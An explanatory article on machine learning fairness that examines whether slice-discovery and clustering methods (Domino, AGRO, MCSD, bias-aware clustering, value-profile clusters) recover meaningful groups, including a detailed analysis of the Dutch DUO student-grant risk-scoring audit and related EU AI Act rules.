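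Human labels can also mislead a method. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two shortcuts and supplied group labels for only one. They compared EVaLS with deep feature reweighting, which retrains a model's last layer on data balanced by group. When the unlabelled shortcut agreed with the class label 95% of the time, deep feature reweighting did about 35 points worse with group labels for one shortcut than with group labels for both. EVaLS, which used no group labels, did better than both deep feature reweighting with labels for one shortcut and a variant of EVaLS that used those labels to choose its settings.

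## Can people say what a discovered group has in common?

People can also judge the groups after the search. In slice discovery, an algorithm looks for subsets of data, called slices, on which a trained model makes many errors and whose members share something people can describe. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet. Hospital data may not record who has a drain, but a doctor who saw the missed X-rays together might notice that they don't show one.

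If people can say what a group has in common, the group seems less likely to be a random collection of errors. But people can find patterns in almost any set of pictures, and when studies checked people's descriptions on further images, many were wrong.

### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino needs a trained classifier and labelled data that the classifier hasn't trained on. It first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that locates it in an abstract space. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same space, so a photo lies close to phrases that describe it.

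Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from $k$ slices. Each slice $S_j$ has its own typical position, mix of labels and mix of predictions. The algorithm looks for the slices that make the data most probable:

$$\max\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's prediction. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to what the image looks like. Suppose the classifier misses a car in a photo that lies equally close to two slices of equal size. Nearly all members of both slices are cars, but the classifier misses 80% of them in the first slice and 10% in the second. With $\gamma=0$, the photo is equally likely to belong to either slice. With $\gamma=1$, the probability that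 it belongs to the first is 89%, and a larger $\gamma$ brings that probability close to 100%.

Domino names a slice by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the slice's most common class, and picking the phrase closest to the result from several thousand candidates. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a test on a widely used image classifier. Among the slices where the classifier missed cars, one seemed to contain photos taken inside cars and another seemed to contain photos of racing cars.

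### A benchmark of slices that already had names

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew the right answer. They used datasets with detailed labels, including CelebA, ImageNet, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. For each case, they chose a labelled attribute and arranged for a model to do badly on it. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a spurious correlation, and some had unusually many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, its first choice of name was correct, or a synonym, for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice.

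Every target in this benchmark is a category that somebody had already named and labelled. An algorithm gets no credit for finding a different group that the model really fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues recognised this problem and added cases with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the target slice are random. This makes the scoring fairer, but only by removing any unnamed groups that an algorithm could have found. The benchmark also credits an algorithm for finding a slice whose only defect is wrong labels.

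The score covers only the ten images that fit a discovered slice best. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also measured precision over the whole slice. On Waterbirds with an ordinary network, the two groups with mismatched backgrounds made up an average of 53% of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching slices, but only 5% of the whole slices. These groups average about 2.5% of the data, so they were only about twice as common in the whole slices as in a random sample. Someone who looked at the top ten images could give the slice a sensible name that didn't fit most of its members.

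On natural-image slices that broke a spurious correlation, Domino's mixture model did worse than the simpler method of sorting images by their label and the model's prediction. That method uses no information about what the images show, and it is close to the error split that EIIL often produces.

### Testing people's descriptions

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices help people work out where a model fails. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs from MS COCO, without planting any errors. They then ran Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, on photos of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each algorithm supplied four slices per object. As a baseline, they made the same number of sets from randomly chosen photos in which the network had missed the object.

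Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 of the 60 sets, without knowing where the sets came from. For each set, they looked at the top 20 images and described a group on which they thought the model did badly. They also marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard the description was to write. Three students described each set, which gave 180 descriptions.

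To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photos of the object by how well they fitted it, then searched the top-ranked photos by hand for up to 40 that matched. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical photos of the same object. They found the required minimum of 15 matching photos for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

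| Source of the images | Descriptions that were correct | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The students found both algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions fitted about the same number of images from each algorithm's slices, but far more were correct for Domino. Descriptions of Domino or PlaneSpot slices that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. How well a description fitted a slice therefore gave almost no indication of whether the model failed on the group it described.

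Johnson and colleagues think the reason is that the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 20% of all giraffes, and also 20% of giraffes near trees. With 200 photos of giraffes near trees, an algorithm can collect the 40 failures into one slice. Everybody would describe the slice as giraffes near trees, and the description would fit every image, but the model does no worse on giraffes near trees than on other giraffes. In the same way, a slice full of older women's faces doesn't show that a model serves older women worse than other people. An auditor would also have to count the older women the model classified correctly.

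The students often disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. For example, they agreed that one slice showed broccoli on pizza but named three different groups for another slice. If the members of that second slice had been people, no one could have told from the slice alone which of the three groups needed help.

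### Groups formed by an adversary

AGRO, a method from Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, goes a step further and uses discovered groups in training. One network, the grouper, gives example $i$ a probability $P_{ig}$ of belonging to group $g$. It bases this on the example's label, its embeddings and the predictions of an ordinary model that didn't train on that example. The grouper and the main model then work against each other. In simplified form,

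$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\max_g\ L_g(\theta,\phi),\qquad L_g=\frac{\sum_i P_{ig}(\phi)\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i P_{ig}(\phi)}$$

AGRO adjusts the grouper's parameters $\phi$ to maximize the worst group's loss and the main model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce it. Lahoti and colleagues' adversary gives each example its own weight, whereas AGRO sorts examples into groups that people can inspect. With random starting values, the grouper tends to put every example in one group, so Paranjape and colleagues first train it to reproduce Domino's clusters.

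On CelebA, AGRO raised accuracy for blond men from 39.6% to 69.2% without using group labels, even for validation. Paranjape and colleagues also tested whether people could see what AGRO's groups had in common. They selected 15 groups with high error rates, five each from CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of film reviews. For each group, they showed annotators a few members and two more examples, one from the same group and one from another. Three annotators from a pool of ten graduate students judged each group.

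The three annotators picked the right example 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 45 answers, this is modest evidence of a shared pattern. The annotators also saw the model's predictions, which could have given the answer away when most of a group had the same prediction. They agreed strongly with each other, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.78. For agreement to be this strong when 30% of answers were wrong, all three must sometimes have chosen the same wrong example, so agreement between people does not guarantee that they have identified what defines a group.

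Some of the patterns in AGRO's groups were plausible shortcuts, such as pairs of opposites in contradictory sentences. But when Paranjape and colleagues divided CelebA into 500 groups, one small group contained photos of a single celebrity with ginger hair. This group is easy to describe, but its errors are in the dataset, which labels the person as blond when the model correctly predicts otherwise.

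### Measuring coherence without predefined slices

In 2026, Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, proposed a way to measure coherence that doesn't depend on a list of known slices. They link each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the embedding space and count how many of these neighbours are also in the slice. The average over the slice $S$ is its manifold compactness:

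$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of example $i$, and 0 otherwise. If each example has ten neighbours and on average eight of them are in the slice, the score is 8. Larger slices would tend to score higher, so Yu and colleagues compare slices of the same size.

On CelebA, compactness was always higher for a narrower group than for the broader group containing it, for example for blond men than for all blond people. By variance, a simpler measure, the narrower group sometimes appeared less coherent. On the public part of the Domino benchmark, compactness ranked four algorithms in almost the same order as precision did. Both checks used groups that already had names, so they don't show that compactness would detect a meaningful group that nobody had labelled.

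Yu and colleagues also built an algorithm, MCSD, that searches directly for a slice with high loss and high compactness. Its high compactness scores are therefore unsurprising, but it also had the highest precision on the benchmark. Its slices had quite different things in common:

| Data searched | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the slice | What the sampled members shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond people | 76.4% | 33.8% | All were men |
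| CelebA, other people | 98.2% | 75.7% | Women in photos with a vintage look |
| Chest X-rays, ill patients | 45.5% | 31.5% | All taken from the front |
| Chest X-rays, healthy patients | 91.0% | 63.3% | All taken from the left side |

The first slice comes close to a group defined by a protected characteristic, although it contains only men with blond hair. The others reflect photographic style or the position of the X-ray machine. All four are coherent, so we can't tell from coherence whether a slice matches a group of people who need protection.

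### Do automatic names hold up?

Automatic naming makes it even easier to get a description. Domino always returns the closest phrase on its list, however poor the fit. Hua, Jin and colleagues (*Discover, Explain, Improve*) explain slices of text with 38 features, including sentence length and the gender, race or religion of people mentioned. They accept a feature if it is significantly more common inside the slice. If the features were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false match, a random slice would have an 86% chance of matching at least one.

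*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) tested automatic names directly. The researchers reasoned that if a name describes a failure, the model should often fail on new images that fit the name. They generated 30 descriptions with each of two versions of Domino, for six kinds of object such as bananas and brooms. The descriptions were nonsensical or left out the object 61.6% of the time with one version and 33.3% with the other. One of these was "a photo of skiing at sandal".

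For each remaining description, the researchers found up to 50 matching images in a large web collection and measured how often two classifiers failed on them. They did the same for descriptions that people had refined using AdaVision, a system that shows users a model's results on new images as they search.

| Average failure rate | ViT-H/14, a strong classifier | ResNet-50, a weaker one |
|---|---|---|
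| Generic description, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first version | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second version | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision, descriptions refined by people | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Images matching Domino's coherent descriptions were somewhat harder to classify than those matching the generic ones, but the strong classifier still classified more than 90% of them correctly. For instance, it failed on only 10% of new images that fitted the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". The comparison favours AdaVision, whose users had searched the same web collection, while Domino had only the original test images. Even so, fluent captions were a poor guide to where the classifiers failed.

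Newer systems rely more on language models. *VISLIX* (2025) uses two models to write an explanation of each slice, and lets users build their own slices to test a hypothesis. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe likely difficulties, and these descriptions guide the search for slices. A slice found this way has a name from the start, but the name reflects the language model's prediction of what would go wrong.

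Yu and colleagues used ChatGPT to interpret a slice of toxic comments in CivilComments. The classifier recognised only 25.2% of the comments in this slice as toxic, compared with 61.2% of all toxic comments. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the toxic comments overall, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT answered that the slice contained historical and ethical discussion, criticism of conservatism and a defence of marginalised groups. Yu and colleagues read the comments and agreed that most were favourable to minorities. Of all these slices, this one is the closest to a value group, but the description covers what the comments express, and the people who wrote them may have little else in common. A useful control would be to give ChatGPT two random samples of toxic comments, because it would probably name a difference between those too.

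Konforti and colleagues warn that a separate naming model can be wrong about why the classifier failed. In their tests on CelebA, where the classifier had to tell men from women, Domino's naming method gave the explanation "man" for a slice of misclassified women, which only repeats the classifier's mistake. Another method produced "native". Their own method, CB-SLICE, uses a classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. They can change one concept at a time to see which ones make the examples in a slice group together. This ties the explanation to the classifier's calculations, but a characteristic missing from the list cannot appear in an explanation. For slices that match no known group, they judged the explanations only by inspecting examples.

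CB-SLICE traced some of the classifier's errors on Waterbirds to the birds' apparent size, whereas the usual explanation is the background. The background alone couldn't explain the errors, because the classifier got about 80% of landbirds on water right. In one slice of misclassified landbirds, the main cause was that the classifier had mistaken the birds for medium-sized ones, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. A description of these birds that included their apparent size would be more accurate than "landbirds on water", the name that the benchmark rewards.

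## Do discovered clusters match legally protected groups in a real audit?

Checking whether a discovered group matches a protected one requires data on who belongs to the protected group, which auditors often lack. In one Dutch case, official statistics made this check possible. From 2012 to 2023, the government agency that pays student grants looked for fraud with a simple scoring rule that put students from non-European families at a disadvantage. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, clustered the same students without using data on their origins, then compared the clusters with the statistics. The cluster with the most high-risk ratings had about twice the usual share of students with a non-European background. But most of its members had no such background, and about two-thirds of the students who did were in other clusters.

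### The scoring rule

Dutch students who leave home receive a larger grant than those who live with their parents. The difference is about €2,000 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, and some students claimed it while still living at home. To find them, the agency, DUO, gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 180:

$$\text{score}=R_1\times(R_2+R_3)$$

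$R_1$ depended on the type of education. It was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1–2), 1.1 for the higher levels (MBO 3–4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. $R_2$ ranged from 5 to 120 points and was higher for younger students and for those who lived closer to their parents. $R_3$ was a smaller correction based on registration records. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

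For example, a 21-year-old student who lived 3 km from their parents had an $R_2$ of 65. Without a correction, their final score was 78 if they attended MBO 1–2, which was high risk, and 52 if they attended university, which was not.

DUO's staff went through the scored list and chose students to check. An outside firm then visited their homes or questioned their neighbours. If DUO concluded that a student had not moved out, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

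None of these steps used ethnicity as a criterion, but the share of students with a non-European background rose sharply across them. The 2014 figures come from *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO had asked to investigate. Students count as having a non-European background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe.

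| Students in 2014 | Number | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk according to the rule | – | 36.0% |
| Chosen by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Checked, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Checked, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

These students were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating from the rule. The staff's choices then widened the gap. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that working instructions, such as not to visit student houses, may have contributed.

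DUO checked students with a non-European background far more often, so it also found more misuse among them. The last row therefore doesn't show that these students misused the grant more often, and the random samples were too small to show whether they did. A method that used DUO's findings as labels would have the same problem as one that learned from reoffending records in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

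### Apology and repayment

Journalists, not a clustering algorithm, uncovered the problem in June 2023, partly by asking lawyers about their clients. Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces* reports that, according to the lawyers, 97.6% of the students in their cases had a migration background. The education minister immediately stopped the risk-based selection and replaced it with random checks.

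In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. According to the Ministerie van OCW's letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough in random samples from 2014 and 2017 to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and for students in higher education. The Dutch data protection authority also concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, as Computable reported.

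In October 2024 a court excluded the evidence from one home visit because of the discriminatory selection. The ministry then decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand resulting from the system since 2012. It expected this to affect about 10,000 students and cost €61 million, including €14 million for administration. The refunds only returned what DUO had taken. In 2026 the government announced separate compensation of up to €2,000 per student and set aside €80 million for it, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

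### How bias-aware clustering works

Holstege and colleagues asked whether an auditor without data on origins could have found the affected students. They adapted hierarchical bias-aware clustering, a 2021 method for finding users whom a recommendation system treats badly. The method needs features of each person and a bias metric, a number that describes how the audited system treated that person. The features were type of education, age band and distance band, and the metric was 1 if the rule rated a student high risk and 0 otherwise. The researchers couldn't use the rule's errors for most students because they had outcomes for only 3,179.

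The algorithm works as follows:

1. It puts everybody in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters it hasn't yet tried to split, it picks the one in which the bias metric varies most. For a metric of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of high-risk ratings, so it picks the cluster whose share is closest to 50%.
3. It divides this cluster in two by the students' features. Each half has a centre, made up of its most common education type, age band and distance band, and each student joins the centre that differs from them on fewer features.
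4. It keeps the split if both halves are above a minimum size and at least one has an average bias metric no lower than the original cluster's.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

The condition on the average in step 4 has no effect, because a cluster's average always lies between the averages of its two parts. The order in step 2 also made no difference in this audit, because the researchers allowed enough rounds to try every cluster. If the software follows the published steps, the risk ratings influenced the clusters only through the minimum size. The researchers chose that size from four values between 5,000 and 30,000, looking for ratings that were similar within clusters and different between them. The clusters are therefore mainly groups of students with similar education, age and distance from home.

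### Why a search finds gaps in random data

Suppose a rule rated 20% of students high risk at random. In a group of 100 students, the share rated high risk would usually be between 12% and 28%. If an auditor looked at 100 such groups and picked the one with the highest share, that share would typically be about 30%. The gap would exist only because the auditor searched for the most extreme group, though it would look like bias against that group. Among new students with the same features, the share would be close to 20%.

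Holstege and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which the bias metric had the same average for everybody. Across 1,000 simulations, the clusters differed substantially in the data that the algorithm had used to form them, but not in data it hadn't used. When the researchers built real differences into the data, those differences still appeared in the unused part, though slightly less often. The remedy is to form the clusters on one part of the data and test them on another.

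Testing several clusters also raises the chance of a false alarm. With three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of the three clusters is about 1.7%. In the simulations, this kept false alarms at or below 5% but made real differences harder to detect.

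Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on 80% of the student records and tested them on the other 42,920 students. In the most heavily flagged cluster, the rule rated 49.5% of students high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else. Another cluster differed from the rest by only two percentage points, but the sample was so large that even this gap had a p-value of about 0.000002.

Chance was never a likely explanation for these gaps, because the rule was a fixed formula that scored students on age, education type and distance from home. Clusters that differed in those features were bound to get different ratings. Holstege and colleagues found a related problem in simulations that used a model's predictions as the bias metric. The standard test often found significant gaps even though the true outcome was unrelated to the features. To discount such gaps, they recommend a permutation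 test, which shuffles the true outcomes many times to measure how large the gaps become when there is nothing real to predict. They used the standard test on the student data. It confirms that the rule treated the clusters differently but doesn't show whether the difference was justified or whom it affected.

### The overlap with non-European background

The algorithm found three clusters among the 214,599 students whom the rule had scored in 2014:

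| Cluster | Students | High risk | Non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living closer to their parents |

The figures for background are estimates. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. Holstege and colleagues then averaged these shares within each cluster. Students with the same combination are always in the same cluster, so the estimates should be close to the true shares.

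Holstege and colleagues don't report precision, recall or enrichment, but their figures are sufficient to calculate all three. Cluster 3 contains about 14,400 students with a non-European background, and the three clusters together contain about 40,900, or 19.1% of the total. This gives

$$\text{precision}=41\%,\qquad \text{recall}\approx\frac{14{,}400}{40{,}900}\approx 35\%,\qquad \text{enrichment}\approx\frac{41\%}{19.1\%}\approx 2.1$$

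Students with a non-European background are clearly overrepresented in cluster 3, but they aren't a majority of it. Cluster 2 contains more of them (about 20,900) because it is much larger. If DUO had used cluster 3 to decide whom to compensate, it would have missed almost two-thirds of the protected group.

The cluster also adds little to what the rule's own ratings would have revealed. The same calculation is possible for the students whom the rule rated high risk, and for those it rated very high risk, with scores of 80 or more:

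| Group of students, 2014 | Precision | Recall | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 3 | 41% | 35% | 2.1 |
| All high-risk students | 36% | 37% | 1.9 |
| Very high risk only | 44% | 18% | 2.3 |

An auditor would have found nearly the same overlap without clustering, by looking at everyone with a high-risk rating. Selecting on education level alone gives higher precision, since 63.3% of the grant recipients at MBO 1–2 had a non-European background.

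These calculations leave out 34,050 students who had no score because DUO didn't know how far they lived from their parents. Algorithm Audit explains that this was common among refugees and other migrants, whose parents' address or identity was often unknown. Comparing the totals suggests that about 40% of the unscored students had a non-European background, nearly the same share as in cluster 3. Including the unscored students lowers the cluster's recall to about 26%.

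### What the match depends on

The clustering used the same three features as the rule it was auditing, and the rule's ratings as the bias metric, so it could only rediscover parts of the rule's scoring table. The rule is designed to give high scores to vocational students who live near their parents. The high-risk ratings in cluster 3 are therefore not independent evidence that the algorithm found the right students.

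The overlap with background is real, because it comes from separate official statistics. But it reflects where students with a non-European background study and live, so any grouping by education and distance would show it. The audit was a favourable test because the rule disadvantaged the protected group through two features, both in the data, and there were few other features that could have led the algorithm to different clusters.

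The method would have failed if the disadvantage had come from anything other than education, age or distance. Two students with the same education, age band and distance band always end up in the same cluster, so clustering can't detect that the agency treated them differently. Much of the disparity arose after the scoring, when staff chose which students to check. Among students with high-risk ratings, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Clustering the ratings could not detect this. Clustering the staff's choices by the same three features would have shown only the part of the disparity that followed those features.

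An auditor also can't tell from the cluster alone which human group it matches. Without the official statistics, an auditor would have seen vocational students who lived near their parents, with more people aged 15–18 and 25–50 than usual. That cluster could be described in at least three ways, by ethnicity, type of education or age. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) names both racialised groups and vocational students among those flagged more often. EU anti-discrimination law protects age and ethnicity, but type of education isn't among the main protected characteristics that Holstege and colleagues list. An auditor who knows Dutch schools might suspect that the cluster is partly about migration, but would be relying on knowledge that isn't in the data.

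Age also complicates the match. Students aged 25–50 had a non-European background more often than younger students, but the rule gave them fewer risk points. Some of the overlap in cluster 3 may therefore come from older vocational students. Half of the students in the cluster didn't have a high-risk rating.

Holstege and colleagues write that their tool can't establish unlawful discrimination by itself, and that its clusters are a starting point for experts, who have to make the legal judgment. They also note that they couldn't analyse precisely how ratings, clusters and background were related, because the statistics were group-level. The result is useful as a warning sign, because an agency that found a cluster with a high-risk rate of 50% would have good reason to ask who was in it. The evidence that the clusters match protected groups is weaker, and it comes partly from people with an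 interest in the tool, since several of the researchers worked for Algorithm Audit, which publishes it.

### Other settings and another year

Algorithm Audit had tried the method on the 2014 data a year earlier, with a minimum cluster size of 25,000. That run also produced three clusters, and the rule rated 53% of the students in the worst one high risk. But this cluster contained only MBO 3–4 students, so it excluded everyone at MBO 1–2, the education type with the largest share of students with a non-European background and the highest multiplier in the rule. The two runs had similar high-risk rates, but an auditor investigating the worst cluster would have looked at different students in each run.

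Holstege and colleagues repeated their analysis for 2019 and say the results were broadly in line with those for 2014. By then, new students in higher education could no longer get the grant, so most recipients were vocational students. The algorithm found two clusters. In one, the rule rated 46% of students high risk, and 36% had a non-European background. In the other, it rated 17% high risk, and 14% had a non-European background.

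The gaps look similar to those of 2014, but the match is much weaker. Judging by the test data, the flagged cluster contained about 74% of all scored students, so recall was about 88% and enrichment only about 1.2. The cluster's precision was 36%, slightly below the 37.7% among all students the rule rated high risk.

The unscored students matter even more in 2019. Among all recipients, including those without a score, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely to get a high-risk rating than students of Dutch origin, with a ratio of 0.9. This was mainly because the distance to their parents was unknown for so many of them. Judging by the published figures, the clustering excluded about 40% of all recipients with a non-European background. The rule's apparent bias that year therefore depends on whether the audit covers all grant recipients or only those with a score.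 Staff still chose students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

### Why the data on origins were missing

The GDPR restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity but not age or sex. DUO therefore asked Statistics Netherlands for figures on groups of students rather than individuals. The office rounded the figures to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Its statistics also only approximate ethnic groups, because it counts the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch if both their parents were born in the Netherlands. The audit therefore could not test whether DUO's system disadvantaged these grandchildren.

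Collecting such data raises concerns besides privacy. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), an audit of Twitter's abuse-detection models, warns that demographic labels can make socially constructed categories seem natural, though it acknowledges that such data can be appropriate and even necessary in many cases. It also notes that auditors without local knowledge may struggle to anticipate which categories or combinations of categories to examine. Discovered groups could help, but somebody still has to recognise what they represent, as the Dutch cluster shows.

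### What EU law now allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, the organisations that develop them or have them developed, to process special categories of data if this was strictly necessary for detecting bias. This exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use the systems, or other kinds of AI.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* deleted that provision in July 2026 and replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a. Deployers of high-risk systems can now also use the exception, and so can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These newly included organisations can use it only if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation's introduction gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, and such tools resemble DUO's rule.

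The processing must still be strictly necessary, as the EU's data protection bodies had requested in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. An organisation also has to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
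- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition makes the quality of discovered groups matter legally as well as technically. If clustering without sensitive data were enough to detect bias, an organisation would find it harder to argue that it needed ethnic data. The Dutch results support the argument that such data is needed, because the clusters missed most of the protected group and only the official statistics showed whom the rule had affected.

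The new article might not have helped in the Dutch case. DUO's rule was a set of tables with fixed points, so it may not count as an AI system under the Act. The ban on sharing also seems to make it difficult for an outside auditor to receive individual records, although the auditor should still be able to get anonymous group statistics like those Statistics Netherlands supplied. Article 4a also doesn't require the newly included organisations to look for bias, so an agency that doesn't want to know whom its scoring rule affects can still choose not to collect the data, unless another law requires it to check.

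## Do clusters of raters match demographic groups or shared values?

The Dutch audit clustered students by their circumstances. Researchers who train language models also cluster people by their judgments, such as which comments they call toxic, in the hope of finding groups with shared values. These rater clusters can predict a person's other judgments better than demographic categories do. In a political survey, the clusters matched people's ideology, which was recorded independently. But in two studies of offensive language, the clusters differed mainly in how readily their members said yes, which may or may not reflect their values.

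### Inferring values from ratings

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use two language models in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. An encoder reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a value profile, a few phrases of ordinary language describing the values that seem to lie behind those ratings. A decoder then uses the profile to predict how that person will rate a new item. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They prompted the encoder without training it, which helped to keep the profiles readable.

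To compare profiles with other descriptions of a rater, they measured how much each description improved the predictions. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the average loss on new ratings when the decoder knows only the item $X$, and $H(Y\mid X,g)$ the average loss when it also has the description $g$. The usable information in $g$ is the difference:

$$I(g\to Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,g)$$

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.80 with the rater's earlier ratings and 0.88 with a shorter description. The earlier ratings then contain 0.20 units of usable information and the description contains 0.12, so the description preserves 60% of the information. This percentage doesn't show how predictable people are, because the earlier ratings could contain little usable information to begin with.

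On the four largest datasets, the raters' earlier ratings were the most informative, and value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of that information. Demographic data generally added little, except on OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion surveys. There, political affiliation was highly predictive, and a full set of demographic answers was more informative than a value profile.

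### Clusters of value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues then looked for a few profiles that could stand in for everybody's. They drew 100 profiles at random as candidates and had the decoder predict the ratings that a person with each profile would give. If $L(r_i,v)$ is the loss from using profile $v$ to predict the ratings of person $r_i$, the algorithm looks for the set $C$ of $k$ profiles with the lowest total loss:

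$$\min_{|C|=k}\ \sum_i\ \min_{v\in C} L(r_i,v)$$

The method starts with $k$ profiles and replaces them one at a time with whichever candidate lowers the total most, until nothing changes. Each rater belongs to the profile that best predicts their ratings. Unlike many earlier methods, it doesn't need raters to have judged the same items.

Two clusters preserved 51% of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on DICES, in which people judge whether chatbot conversations are toxic. Eight clusters gave predictions about as good as those from a separate profile for each person. Clusters preserved less on a hate-speech dataset and a dataset of moral judgments, but at least 20%.

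The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic variable, even when there were no more clusters than demographic groups. Two clusters beat country on DICES, and four beat political ideology on OpinionQA. But the comparison favours the clusters, because the algorithm uses some of each person's ratings to assign them to a cluster, whereas their demographic group is based on only one answer about who they are.

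The makeup of the clusters differed greatly between the two datasets. On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of people who called themselves conservative, and another mostly of people who called themselves liberal, although the algorithm had no access to these labels. Sorensen and colleagues treat ideology as a demographic variable, but it is closer to a value group, and people's descriptions of their own politics provide the kind of independent evidence needed to show that clusters match such groups. A general tendency to say yes couldn't easily produce this result, because liberals and conservatives each agree with some political statements and reject others.

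On DICES, raters from every demographic category were spread almost evenly across the four clusters. This makes a large demographic difference between clusters unlikely, but with only 160 raters, an average of 40 per cluster, a moderate one could go undetected. The profiles from the two-cluster version suggest that raters differed instead in how sensitive they were to toxicity. One profile included "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm". Sorensen and colleagues conclude that this overall sensitivity is an important dimension of disagreement. More specific views, such as "Context and intent matter", appeared only with four clusters.

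These phrases sound like values, but the encoder writes them from the ratings alone. If somebody rarely answers "toxic", a language model asked to describe their values may well write that they tolerate offensive language. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the encoder may choose among them arbitrarily. In another test, Gemini could tell which of two profiles went with which predictions with 80% to 96% accuracy. This shows that the decoder uses the profiles sensibly, but not that the profiles describe the raters correctly.

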